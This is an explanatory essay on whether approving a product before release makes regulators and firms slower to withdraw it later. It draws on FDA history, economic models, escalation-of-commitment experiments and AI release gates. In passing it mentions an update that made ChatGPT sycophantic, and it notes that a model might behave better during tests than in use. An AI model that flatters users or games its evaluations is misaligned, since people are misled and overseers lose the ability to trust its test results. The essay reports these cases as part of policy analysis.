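# Does pre-deployment sign-off make organisations slower to act on later evidence of harm?

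## What sign-off and reversal are, and how delay is measured

Pre-deployment sign-off is the formal decision, by a regulator or someone inside a company, that a product or a change to it may go out to users. Governments require it for new drugs and some medical devices, and many software companies require it before an engineer may change a running system. In 2026 the United States government came close to requiring it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The question is whether an organisation that gave or received an approval acts more slowly on later evidence of harm than it would have acted on the same evidence without the approval. This slower or weaker response is called status-quo lock-in. It matters for AI because no test finds every fault, so the safety of a release depends partly on someone withdrawing it if it proves harmful. An approval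 step that stops some bad models but makes the rest harder to withdraw could leave the public no better off. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford count three serious federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released.

### Sign-off and reversal

For a drug, sign-off is the regulator's permission to sell it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives this permission after reviewing the trials, and a new heart valve may need the FDA's permission too. In software, sign-off is often a colleague's or a committee's approval of a change before an engineer puts it live. Some sign-offs have no end date, while an expiring approval lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it.

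AI companies have release gates, which are the tests a model must pass and the decision that follows. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes the gate the company used at the time. Staff ran automated evaluations and safety checks on a candidate model, experts talked to it, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The company then decided whether to launch.

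Analysts disagree about whether the United States also has a government gate. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), says the government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and applies it. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues the opposite in *The Trump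 Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It points out that OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and that Axios then reported a "green light" from the administration for a broad launch, which in practice is hard to tell from a sign-off. The White House had still not published its testing framework in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not look up what standard a model has to meet or on what grounds the government would later reverse a decision.

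Reversal is any act that undoes or narrows a release. It takes several forms:

- Withdrawal ends the sale or availability of a product, as when a manufacturer stops supplying a painkiller to pharmacies.
- Recall removes or corrects products that users already have, as when the maker of an infusion pump sends technicians round the hospitals to replace a faulty alarm.
- Rollback returns a running system to its earlier version. An engineer puts last week's build of a payment service back, or, as OpenAI did in April 2025, a company puts back the previous GPT-4o.
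- Suspension and restricted access stop or narrow the use of a product that its maker may yet restore. An AI company might limit a model to vetted customers while it looks into a report of misuse.

Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. These measures depend on the developer still running the model. Once a company has published open weights (the model's parameters, free to download), it can take down its own copy but cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

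Legal terms don't always match ordinary usage, which can make counts inaccurate. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law and would take legal action against. Correction includes repair, relabelling and patient monitoring, so a device "recall" can leave every unit in place. "Market withdrawal" sounds more serious, but the term is used for minor violations or when there is no violation, as in routine stock rotation. The FDA also sorts recalls into three classes by hazard, from Class I (a reasonable probability of serious harm or death) to Class III (harm unlikely), so a recall's class doesn't show how quickly the firm acted.

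Every form of reversal has a reversal cost, which is the total burden of undoing the release, including money spent, disruption to users, legal proceedings and damage to reputation. A rollback on a company's own servers may take an evening's work, while removing an implant from patients requires surgery.

### The clock

Five dates mark the life of a harmful release:

1. Release, when the first users get the product.
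2. First credible evidence of harm, meaning a report that a competent person would follow up.
3. Evidence sufficient for a decision, enough that a reviewer with no stake in the product would reverse the release.
4. The decision to reverse.
5. The product actually gone from shelves, hospitals or servers.

Detection time runs from release to the first credible evidence of harm. Reaction time runs from that evidence to the decision to withdraw the product. The time between that decision and the product's removal is mostly spent on logistics.

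Some of these dates are easier to find than others, and the third is a judgement that no archive records. FDA guidance treats a recall as initiated when the firm first communicates about it to its direct customers or the public. This gives researchers a clear date just after the decision, but no date for the deliberation before it. Software teams know to the minute when they released a change, but may not know when the harm began. Surfing Complexity's *The demon of the gaps*, a blog post on software failures, describes incidents in which engineers cannot tell when the problem began because none of their existing measurements register what customers are experiencing.

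Lock-in can appear only in reaction time, because people can't resist evidence they don't yet have. People who approved a product may be reluctant to hear bad news about it. Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment when it keeps people on a course because they chose it. Approval could well also make people look less hard for harm, and so lengthen detection. That would be a real drawback of sign-off, but it is a failure of monitoring and has a different remedy, which is to look harder. Nobody could distinguish it in the data from a harm that was difficult to see.

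The time from launch to withdrawal combines the time until harm is first reported with the time from that report to withdrawal. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a review of the world literature, gives a median of 8 years from launch to the first reported reaction and 18 years from launch to the first withdrawal. The ten-year gap between these medians is not necessarily the typical delay between report and withdrawal, because the difference between two medians does not always equal the median of the differences. To measure that delay, a researcher needs each drug's own pair of dates.

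### Three ways to misread a delay

Approval filters out common harms. Those that get past it tend to be rare, and rare harms take longer to notice however alert everyone is. If a product harms each user with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n users produce no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one case, that figure must fall to 0.05, which happens when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), recommended that surgeons use it in reverse: after n operations without a given complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n (for n above 30).

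Suppose a product gains 1,000 new users a week, and that any harm is immediate and somebody reports it.

| Rate of harm | Users needed for a 95% chance of one case | Time at 1,000 new users a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 weeks |

Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies the rule of three to drug trials: a reaction that nobody has among 1,000 people may still affect up to 0.3% of later users. In a pre-release trial of 3,000 people, a harm that affects 1 in 100 users would almost certainly appear, but there is about a 74% chance that a harm affecting 1 in 10,000 would not. An approved product may therefore still have the rarer harm when it reaches the market, while an unapproved product may have either.

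Two hypothetical firms each withdraw their product exactly one week after the first case of harm, which arrives at the 95% mark for both. The firm that skipped approval and sold a product with a 1-in-100 harm withdraws it about nine days after launch. The firm that sold an approved product with a 1-in-10,000 harm takes 31 weeks. Measured from launch, approval seems to have made the second firm more than twenty times slower, although both firms reacted to their first case at the same speed.

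Reaction time is also longer for rarer harms. If reviewers want five cases before they will decide, the four further cases take on average 400 more users for the more common harm and 40,000 for the rarer one, or three days against 40 weeks. This assumes that a single case can be recognised as caused by the product. Detection can take much longer when the harm also happens to people who never used it, as many harms do. If 1 user in 100 would have had a heart attack anyway over the period and the drug adds 1 in 10,000, it takes some four million users before the extra cases amount to twice the ordinary random scatter in the count, which at 1,000 new users a week is 77 years. Delay also varies with the kind of harm. For withdrawn anti-obesity drugs, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median wait for a first report of 5.5 years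 for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse.

The rule of three is less reliable for AI models because it depends on later users resembling the people in the test. Someone who spends a week searching for a prompt that defeats a safeguard differs from the typical user.

Most evidence on withdrawal delays also has a selection problem, because it comes from products that were eventually withdrawn. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* starts from 407 withdrawn medicines and keeps the 95 for which death was a documented reason. A drug that killed people and stayed on sale everywhere has the longest delay of all, but it isn't in the sample. If ten drugs are equally harmful, and regulators withdraw five after two years and never withdraw the others, every delay on the list will be two years. The review gives some indication of the missing cases, because 16 of its 95 products remained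 on sale in some countries after at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

Such lists also make recent regulators look quicker than they are. A list that closes in 2011 can include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within six years, but it can include a drug launched in 1960 that took 50 years to withdraw. The review of 462 products found shorter delays for more recent launches. Some of that may be real improvement, but a list built this way would show a similar trend even if regulators had not become faster.

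Hindsight can also distort measures of delay. The longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* is 56 years, for phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy drug. A death was reported in 1929, and the drug was withdrawn in Sweden in 1985. One death in 1929 may not have been a reason to act, because widely used drugs gather stray reports and many of those lead nowhere. A researcher who works backwards from the withdrawal will pick out the report that proved right and miss similar reports about drugs that proved harmless.

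The measured delay can depend heavily on the date chosen for the first credible evidence of harm. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later wrote that such remarks "were hinting at something important". The delay started before the release if those remarks were the first credible evidence, but it was less than a day if the evidence came on the Sunday after release, when OpenAI considered the problem clear and soon began the rollback.

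Hindsight probably affects the two groups differently. Approved products come with trial files and often with compulsory reporting, so researchers looking back have more records to search and are more likely to find an early sign of harm. That alone would make organisations look slower to act on approved products. Researchers can guard against this by deciding beforehand what will count as first evidence, applying the same rule to every product, and checking whether the result holds under a stricter or looser rule. Companies can do the same for their own releases by setting a trigger before release, meaning a measurable event that starts a review or a reversal.

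### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares how organisations respond to evidence of harm with and without prior sign-off. The cases must be similar in the severity of the harm, the strength of the evidence and how hard the product is to withdraw. A firm that can roll back a product overnight will be faster than one that must trace 50,000 implants, regardless of sign-off. The comparison must also include products that were never withdrawn. The simplest way to include them is to measure the share of products off the market within, say, two years of the first credible evidence, as well as how long the completed withdrawals took.

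To find lock-in, the test must also meet a harder requirement and hold knowledge of the product's benefits equal, so that the only remaining difference is the earlier approval. The trials behind an approval are evidence, often good evidence, that the product does something useful. A regulator who knows that a drug prevents strokes should want more proof of harm before withdrawing it than one who knows nothing of its benefits. The better-informed regulator will therefore be slower, and may be right to be.

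Regulators won't assign drug approvals at random to test whether sign-off delays reversal, but researchers can compare similar cases. They can study one product that is approved in one country and sold without approval in another, or two similar software changes at the same company, only one of which went through an approval board. In a laboratory, they can randomly assign who makes the first decision and then show everyone the same bad news. This isolates the effect on individual judgement, but it leaves out lawyers, procedures and the burden of proof, which determines who must supply the evidence and who wins when it is unclear.

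## Three answers to the question

Researchers disagree about whether approval delays action on later evidence of harm. Some expect approved products to stay on the market longer after such evidence appears, because approval gives officials and firms reasons to defend them. Others expect approved products to be withdrawn sooner, because approval produces evidence and establishes an authority that can act on it. A third answer is that approval makes little difference once you account for how hard it is to undo a release.

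### Sign-off locks decisions in

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed the best-known version of this view from the history of the FDA. In September 2004, the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after evidence mounted that it caused heart attacks and strokes. In *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (2006), Carpenter traced the FDA's weak control over approved drugs to its concern for its reputation and to the fact that it has most of its power before a drug goes on sale.

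In a 2007 outline of *Reputation and Power*, his history of the FDA, Carpenter describes an agency whose influence over drug companies rests on its public image as a protector of patients. Withdrawing a drug puts that image at risk because it looks like an admission that the agency let a dangerous product through. The FDA's structure made the problem worse. Its Office of New Drugs, which approves drugs, also had legal authority over them once they were on sale, while the epidemiologists in the Office of Drug Safety could only advise. The Office of New Drugs still had both jobs in 2010, when The New York Review of Books reviewed the book.

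Carpenter's evidence comes largely from insiders. John Nestor, an FDA medical reviewer, told Congress in 1963 that the agency discouraged reviewers from reopening past approvals. In 2004 David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the Senate that the division that approves a drug "regards it as its own child" and is typically the greatest obstacle to dealing with the drug's safety problems. Testimony from two dissenters four decades apart makes the pattern plausible, but neither could show how the FDA would have treated the same evidence about a drug it had never approved. Carpenter concedes the claim is "certainly difficult to prove".

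Concern for reputation could also speed up a withdrawal. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's book, points out that approving a harmful product is a highly visible mistake that exposes regulators to media attacks and congressional investigations. Leaving the product on sale once the harm is public makes that mistake worse. If so, officials who care about their reputation will be slow to act on evidence in internal files but will act quickly once newspapers have it.

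A regulator may also be slow because it is protecting the industry. Companies have paid fees towards the FDA's drug reviews since 1992, and *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes a more cooperative relationship between agency and industry since then. Carpenter doubts that industry influence explains most of the FDA's history. In a 2010 interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, *Science and Politics at the FDA*, he pointed out that drug companies strongly opposed many of the powers the agency gained. A regulator under industry influence would be slow to act even against products it had never approved, which distinguishes this explanation from one based on sign-off.

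The law can also produce lock-in, even when nobody cares about reputation. Unclear evidence is enough to keep a new drug off the market, but not enough to remove one that has been approved. Carpenter adds that the FDA loses much of its bargaining power when it approves a drug. Companies answer the agency's requests quickly and completely while they wait for a decision, but may not once they have approval. By September 2004 companies had promised the FDA 1,191 follow-up studies of drugs already on sale, and had not started 68% of them.

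Unstarted studies delay the detection of harm, so they are evidence of poor monitoring more than of lock-in. The FDA's lack of intermediate penalties bears on lock-in more directly. Carpenter writes that, at the time, the agency could not fine a company that failed to start a promised study or restrict its advertising. It could only suspend the drug's approval, which would have punished patients and their doctors as well. An official who can only do nothing or remove a drug will probably wait longer to act than one who also has a milder penalty. The FDA has since gained the power to fine.

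Procedure can also cause delay. When Pharmaceutical Executive asked why even small changes at the FDA took so long, Carpenter answered that what looks like resistance often comes from officials' worries about their legal obligations and limits. In software, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim argue in their book *Accelerate* (2018) that approval by an outside board slows a team's repairs as well as its other changes. An organisation that requires approval for every change also requires it for changes that undo mistakes, unless its rules make an exception.

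Later writers on the FDA give this view some support. *Pharmaceutical Drugs of Uncertain Value* (2019), a study of the agency's growing reliance on evidence gathered after approval, describes the FDA as on guard against political threats and resistant to criticism of the follow-up studies it orders. A former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for the magazine Asterisk defends much of the modern agency's record but says, with qualifications, that its oversight of approved drugs has been too lax.

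### Sign-off makes later action possible

In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency that could both license powerful AI systems and take those licences away. On this view, the two powers belong together, and an approval step gives a regulator much of what it needs to act later.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI regulators could learn from how the FDA makes companies produce evidence about their products. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who holds that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The report grew out of a workshop with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, takes no position on whether the United States needs an AI agency.

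That information is also useful later, when something goes wrong. Suppose 1% of patients in a drug's trial had heart attacks, and hospital records later show 2% among similar patients. An official can see that something may have changed. Without the trial, 2% might be normal for people that ill. Trial files also show what the company knew and when. The AI Now Institute expects similar record-keeping at AI companies to provide "legal hooks" for enforcement after release. Without such records, it says, action against a harmful AI system often starts with a journalist, a whistleblower or an outside researcher, long after the harm.

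Approval also gives a regulator influence over a company's later behaviour. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test a product before going further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for its next application. That gives it a reason to withdraw a product when the regulator asks, even if the regulator would struggle to force it to. This is the main rival to the lock-in view, and Carpenter is an author of both.

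Companies' record on follow-up studies suggests that the incentive has limits. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of study commitments for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85. If the prospect of future approvals isn't enough to make a company finish a study, it may not be enough to make the company give up a profitable drug.

A regulator can also have the power to remove products without having the power to approve them. In 1906 the United States gave federal officials the power to inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but it added approval only in 1938. In 1937 a poisonous medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide, which the FDA had never approved, killed more than 100 people. According to Asterisk, the agency went to extraordinary lengths to get the rest out of shops and medicine cabinets. But the FDA later reversed its own approvals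 on a large scale. After Congress told it in 1962 to judge whether drugs worked as well as whether they were safe, it removed ineffective drugs that it had approved under the old law. This may have been easy for its reputation, because Congress had changed the standard and officials could withdraw a drug without saying that they had been wrong.

The AI Now Institute concedes that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on sale. This drop is relative to the FDA's own power before approval. Evidence for lock-in would have to compare the FDA after approval with a regulator that never had an approval step, and such a regulator might be weaker still.

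It is unclear whether any of this would carry over to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs and find that AI meets them poorly. Several of these mismatches would make a model harder to withdraw than a drug, or leave the regulator with a worse basis for deciding.

A drug is one molecule, so reports from thousands of patients are all evidence about the same product. But developers and their customers keep modifying a model, by training it further or building other software around it, and each change can alter its risks. A regulator may not know whether an incident with one version is evidence against another, or which versions a withdrawal order should cover.

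The evidence from testing is also weaker for AI models than for drugs. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have decades of statistics on it. People who test AI models mostly look for dangers they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model might behave better during tests than in use. Such test results would give an official little to compare later incidents with.

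Withdrawing a model may also fail to end the danger, because someone can steal its parameters or build a similar model in a country with looser rules, whereas an abandoned drug harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the most severe harms may be hard to escape once they have happened, in which case reacting quickly afterwards would help little.

They leave open the possibility of approving AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they think better tests and lighter forms of AI regulation could supply some of what is missing. The AI Now Institute is more hopeful about approving particular uses of AI, such as a program that reads X-rays, than the general-purpose models underneath.

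### Reversal cost matters more than approval

On the third view, reaction time depends mostly on how hard a product is to withdraw. A team that can roll back a change in minutes loses little by doing so on a suspicion of harm, whether or not anyone signed off on the change beforehand.

The most useful formal work here is an economic model by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*. They don't defend this view, but their model shows how a decision-maker with no reputation to protect would treat release and withdrawal.

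In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. The current probability that it is good is q. Before release, the decision-maker can give up on the product, release it, or pay for more testing. Test results arrive as a noisy stream that tends upwards if the product is good and downwards if it is bad, and q rises and falls with them. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, perhaps at a different rate. Meanwhile, society gains steadily if the product is good and loses steadily if it is bad. The decision-maker can withdraw the product at any time but can't bring it back.

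Henry and colleagues prove that the best policy consists of three fixed thresholds:

- Give up testing if q falls to s*.
- Release the product if q rises to S*.
- Withdraw a released product if q falls to z*.

They also prove that z* lies between s* and S*. Suppose z* is 40% and S* is 80%. If a product has a 60% chance of being good, an unbiased decision-maker will leave it on sale if it is already being sold, but require more testing if it isn't, even though the evidence is the same.

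The two products are treated differently because people learn about them differently. A firm can gather evidence before release without exposing the public, but after release evidence comes only from continued use, and withdrawal ends it for good. Suppose a product benefits society by 10 a week if it is good and harms it by 10 a week if it is bad. At a 45% chance of being good, another week on sale has an expected value of −1. But if that week would reveal whether the product is good, accepting the expected loss of 1 gives a 45% chance of gaining 10 every week from then on. It therefore makes sense to delay withdrawal, even though withdrawal costs nothing in the basic model. Henry and colleagues mention that a withdrawal cost would be easy to add, which would lower the withdrawal threshold further.

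They then hand the product to a firm. The firm pays for the testing and earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, because its customers can't interpret the technical evidence. Left alone, the firm would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The model compares three ways of controlling the firm.

| Regime | Who decides when to stop testing | Who decides on release | Who decides on withdrawal | Does the firm pay for harm? |
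|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Firm | Firm | Firm | Yes |
| Withdrawal regulation | Firm | Firm | Regulator | No |
| Authorisation | Firm | Regulator | Regulator | No |

The best level of damages depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm, as a vaccine protects people who never bought it. If there is no such benefit, liability alone is enough, because a firm that pays for all the harm will make the same decisions as society would. Otherwise, damages should be set below the full harm. A firm that pays for all the harm of a bad product but receives only part of the value of a good one will stop testing and withdraw products too early.

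Henry and colleagues compare withdrawal regulation with a level of liability that would make the firm withdraw at exactly the same point. A release is worth more to the firm under withdrawal regulation because it pays no damages, so it keeps testing despite worse results than it would accept under liability. When testing is cheap, it also releases sooner.

Under authorisation, the regulator announces both the release threshold and the withdrawal threshold in advance, and the firm decides only when to give up testing. If the benefit to others is small, the firm tests for too long because it hopes to profit and won't bear the harm. Damages can correct this, and the regulator can keep both thresholds at their ideal levels. If the benefit to others is large, the firm gives up too soon. The regulator should then drop damages and lower both thresholds, so that the firm can release the product more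 easily and keep it on sale longer. This makes testing a better investment for the firm, and is what Henry and colleagues mean when they say that authorisation should be lenient.

So a regulator may be slow to withdraw a product because it promised to be, in return for tests that nobody would otherwise have paid for. By the time evidence of harm appears, the firm has already done the testing, and the public would be better off if the regulator broke its promise, but the model assumes that it can't. Henry and colleagues add that the case for leniency is weaker where the government can subsidise the testing.

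Henry and colleagues find the pattern broadly consistent with how real regulators behave, but the match is loose. The aviation regulator lets manufacturers do much of their own certification, and one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. For drugs, however, they attribute lax control after approval to unreliable reports of side effects, which is unrelated to rewarding companies for testing.

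The model shows that a product can stay on sale despite evidence that would have blocked its release, even when nobody is biased. It can't show that approval is harmless, because it assumes a regulator who cares only about society's welfare and sees every test result, which rules out Carpenter's mechanism.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation brings reversal cost in. Suppose a product is worth 100 if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it does harm worth 10 a week until someone reverses the release, and the reversal itself costs 20. If reversal takes T weeks and the chance that the product is safe is p, release is worthwhile when

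100p > (1 − p)(10T + 20).

If an organisation takes four weeks to reverse the release of an unsafe product, the loss is 60, and release is worthwhile if the chance that the product is safe is above 37.5%. If reversal takes 30 weeks, the loss is 320, and the chance must be above about 76%.

| Weeks until reversal | Chance of safety needed, reversal cost 20 | Chance of safety needed, no reversal cost |
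|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | about 29% |
| 30 | about 76% | 75% |

With a 30-week delay, removing the reversal cost barely reduces the loss, because nearly all of the loss is harm done while the product is still in use. The reversal cost adds to the loss mainly by making people wait.

The same numbers show how an approval step could backfire. Suppose that without one, 60% of released products are safe and reversal takes four weeks. The average release is worth 60 − 24 = 36. Now suppose an approval step raises the share of safe products to 75% but slows reversal to 30 weeks. The average release is worth 75 − 80 = −5. If reversal still took four weeks, the average would be 60. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of an approval step can depend on whether it causes lock-in, and how much.

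### When reluctance to withdraw is rational

Suppose the same product will be obsolete in 30 weeks, and somebody must make a final decision today on whether the public gets it. From now on, the product would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and do 300 of harm if it is unsafe. If it isn't out yet, an unbiased decision-maker withholds it when 100p is less than 300(1 − p), where p is the chance that it is safe. This is true when p is below 75%.

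If the product is already on sale, withdrawing it costs 20. Withdrawal is then justified only if keeping the product would lose more than 20 on average, which happens when the chance that it is safe is below 70%. Between 70% and 75%, the decision-maker should keep the product, even though it would have been wrong to release it. In general, for benefit B, harm H and reversal cost K, the withholding threshold is H/(B + H) and the withdrawal threshold is (H − K)/(B + H). The gap between them is K/(B + H), which is five percentage points here. For an implant with a reversal cost of 200, the gap is 50 points, so the implant should stay in place unless the chance that it is safe falls below 25%.

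An organisation may demand more evidence to withdraw a product than to withhold it without being biased. To prove bias, a researcher would have to show that the gap is larger than the expense and disruption of withdrawing the product justify.

Suppose the evidence puts the chance of safety at 60%. By the public's reckoning the product should go, because 60% is below 70%. It might stay on sale anyway, for several reasons:

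- The official who approved it would suffer embarrassment worth another 60. For that official the reversal cost is 80, and the withdrawal threshold is 55%. This is Carpenter's mechanism. The official is reasoning perfectly well, but about the wrong costs.
- The official reads the evidence too kindly and puts the chance of safety at 72%. This is how escalation of commitment might work.
- The law requires proof that the product is more likely unsafe than safe, so nobody can order a withdrawal until the chance of safety falls below 50%.

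These causes need different remedies, even though an outsider would see the same result from each: a product still on sale after it should have been withdrawn. Giving the decision to an official who didn't approve the product would address the embarrassment and probably the tendency to read the evidence too charitably, but it wouldn't change the legal standard.

### Where the answers part

The disagreement is partly about psychology. The lock-in view holds only if people who approved a product respond less to bad news about it than newcomers with the same information. If experiments show no such effect, Carpenter's argument could still be right, because it depends on what officials stand to lose, not on how they read evidence. A strong effect should appear wherever someone signs off a product, including in companies with no regulator.

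Both sides can cite real legal provisions. Approval can bring reporting duties and a power to withdraw, but it can also bring a presumption in the product's favour. For example, Henry and colleagues note that courts presume a granted patent is valid, which puts a high burden of proof on anyone who challenges it. Legislators could require approval and still leave the burden of proof on the company afterwards, so evidence of lock-in under one statute may have little bearing on another.

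The most direct test is to compare how quickly regulators remove approved and unapproved products, given equally good evidence of equally serious harm. Neither Carpenter nor the AI Now Institute makes this comparison systematically. If regulators remove unapproved products faster, that supports the lock-in view. If they remove them more slowly, or never find out about the harm, that supports the view that approval makes action possible. Officials often know less about the benefits of unapproved products, which complicates this comparison too.

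The technical difficulty of reversal is easier to measure. If it explains most of the variation in speed, software teams with heavy approval procedures should still reverse quickly when they can easily roll back a release, and makers of unapproved implants should still be slow. When a frontier model runs on its developer's own servers, switching back to the previous version takes little engineering time. Slow reversals there would need another explanation, such as customers who depend on the model.

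## Do people who approved something resist later evidence against it?

In the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, from 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw gave 240 business students the accounts of a struggling company with two divisions. Some students chose which division should receive $10 million, while the rest read that somebody else had already chosen. Staw then told half the students that, five years later, the chosen division had recovered, and the other half that it was still losing money. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

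*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen a division to fund and then got bad news about it put 64.8% of the new money, about $13.0 million, back into that division. Those who got good news put back 46.0%, about $9.2 million. The pattern was weaker among students who hadn't made the first choice. An official who approves a product and later reads reports of harm is in a similar position to the students who chose a division and then got bad news.

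### Whether the effect replicates

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students in Staw's experiment didn't have enough information to make an economically sound choice. A division in trouble may need money more than a healthy one, so the experiment can show that people treat failing and successful projects differently, but not that they are wrong to do so.

Attempts to replicate Staw's finding have had mixed results. In 1993, Armstrong and colleagues mentioned many successful replications and extensions, and knew of only one failed direct replication. In that study, from the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer reran the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect, and their 96 subjects put only 46% of the money back into their first choice. Armstrong and colleagues then adapted the case to advertising and product design, expecting to find the effect again. Across seven comparisons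 with 365 students, the students put an average of 54.1% into their first choice after bad news and 55.2% after good news. But all of these students had made the first choice themselves, so the experiments don't compare people who were responsible for it with people who weren't.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, did make that comparison. They gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to a sample of 365 people, after excluding those who answered too fast or too slowly. People put somewhat more into the division that was doing well, whoever had chosen it. The study found no clear evidence that bad news affected people differently when the choice was their own. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 70% of the time.

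Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first choice in writing. Białek and colleagues omitted this step because writing out reasons also improves people's memory of the case. But approvals usually come with written reasons, so the omitted step may be the part of Staw's experiment that most resembles a sign-off.

Other recent results are less negative. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. FORRT, a group that keeps records of replications, lists a 2022 replication of Staw's original paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, as mixed. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made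 the investment themselves. Responsibility therefore probably has some effect, but a smaller and less reliable one than Staw found.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, pooled many studies of what makes escalation more likely, but it doesn't settle whether people resist evidence against something because they approved it. The studies also cover money already spent and how close a project is to completion, either of which can keep people in a failing project that somebody else approved. And if journals turned down studies that found no effect, pooling the published ones will overstate the effect.

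### Supervisors and bankers

Evidence from real workplaces is less likely to be an artefact of using students and imaginary money. In 1988 David Schoorman compared supervisors' ratings of 354 clerical workers in a large public-sector organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in hiring a worker and agreed with the choice gave higher ratings than supervisors who had no part in it, while those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings.

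Some of these supervisors may have given low ratings because they were good judges of people. Otherwise, the low ratings suggest that the supervisors were attached to their own earlier opinions, since loyalty to an official decision can't explain why someone who opposed it stays critical. On an approval committee, the same tendency would make the members who voted for approval slow to accept evidence of harm and the dissenters quick to accept it.

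Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, looked for this resistance in banks. A bank that has lent to a failing business has to decide when to set money aside for the loss (a provision) and when to write the loan off. In nine years of data from 132 Californian banks, provisions and write-offs tended to follow the departure of senior managers. They did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that the banks were dismissing managers whose loans had gone bad.

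*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) studied 79 changes of chief executive at Indian state-owned banks. The outgoing chief executives had reached the government's retirement age, so poor results can't have caused the changes. Provisions for bad loans rose by 8.5% relative to income in the new chief executive's first quarter, with no such rise in the outgoing chief executive's last quarter. This fits the idea that people who approved a loan are slow to admit that it has failed, but new chief executives also have their own motives for raising provisions.

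The extra provisions predicted later bad loans. But lending also fell by about 7% in the year of the change, and the bank's shares lost 1.7% around the announcement of the new chief executive's results. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that newcomers were mainly protecting themselves, because a new chief executive doesn't know which old loans are sound and may suffer if they fail. So if a new official withdraws a product that a predecessor kept on sale, the predecessor may have been too slow or the newcomer may have been too quick.

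### Early optimism

In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case with a right answer. A company had launched a new valve for trucks, and two years later sales were disappointing because of a production fault that nobody could correct. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to drop the valve and sell the equipment. Of the 130 people whose answers counted, 68 (52%) chose to keep the valve.

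Some participants had made the launch decision and then become the valve's brand manager. Others had only given an anonymous opinion to a boss who made the decision, and had then spent the two years on a different project. This difference mattered little once Biyalogorsky and colleagues accounted for what each person now believed about the product (p = 0.12, which doesn't rule out a modest effect). The researchers attributed most of the persistence to early optimism. People who had started with a high opinion of the valve read the new figures too favourably, even if they hadn't decided to launch it.

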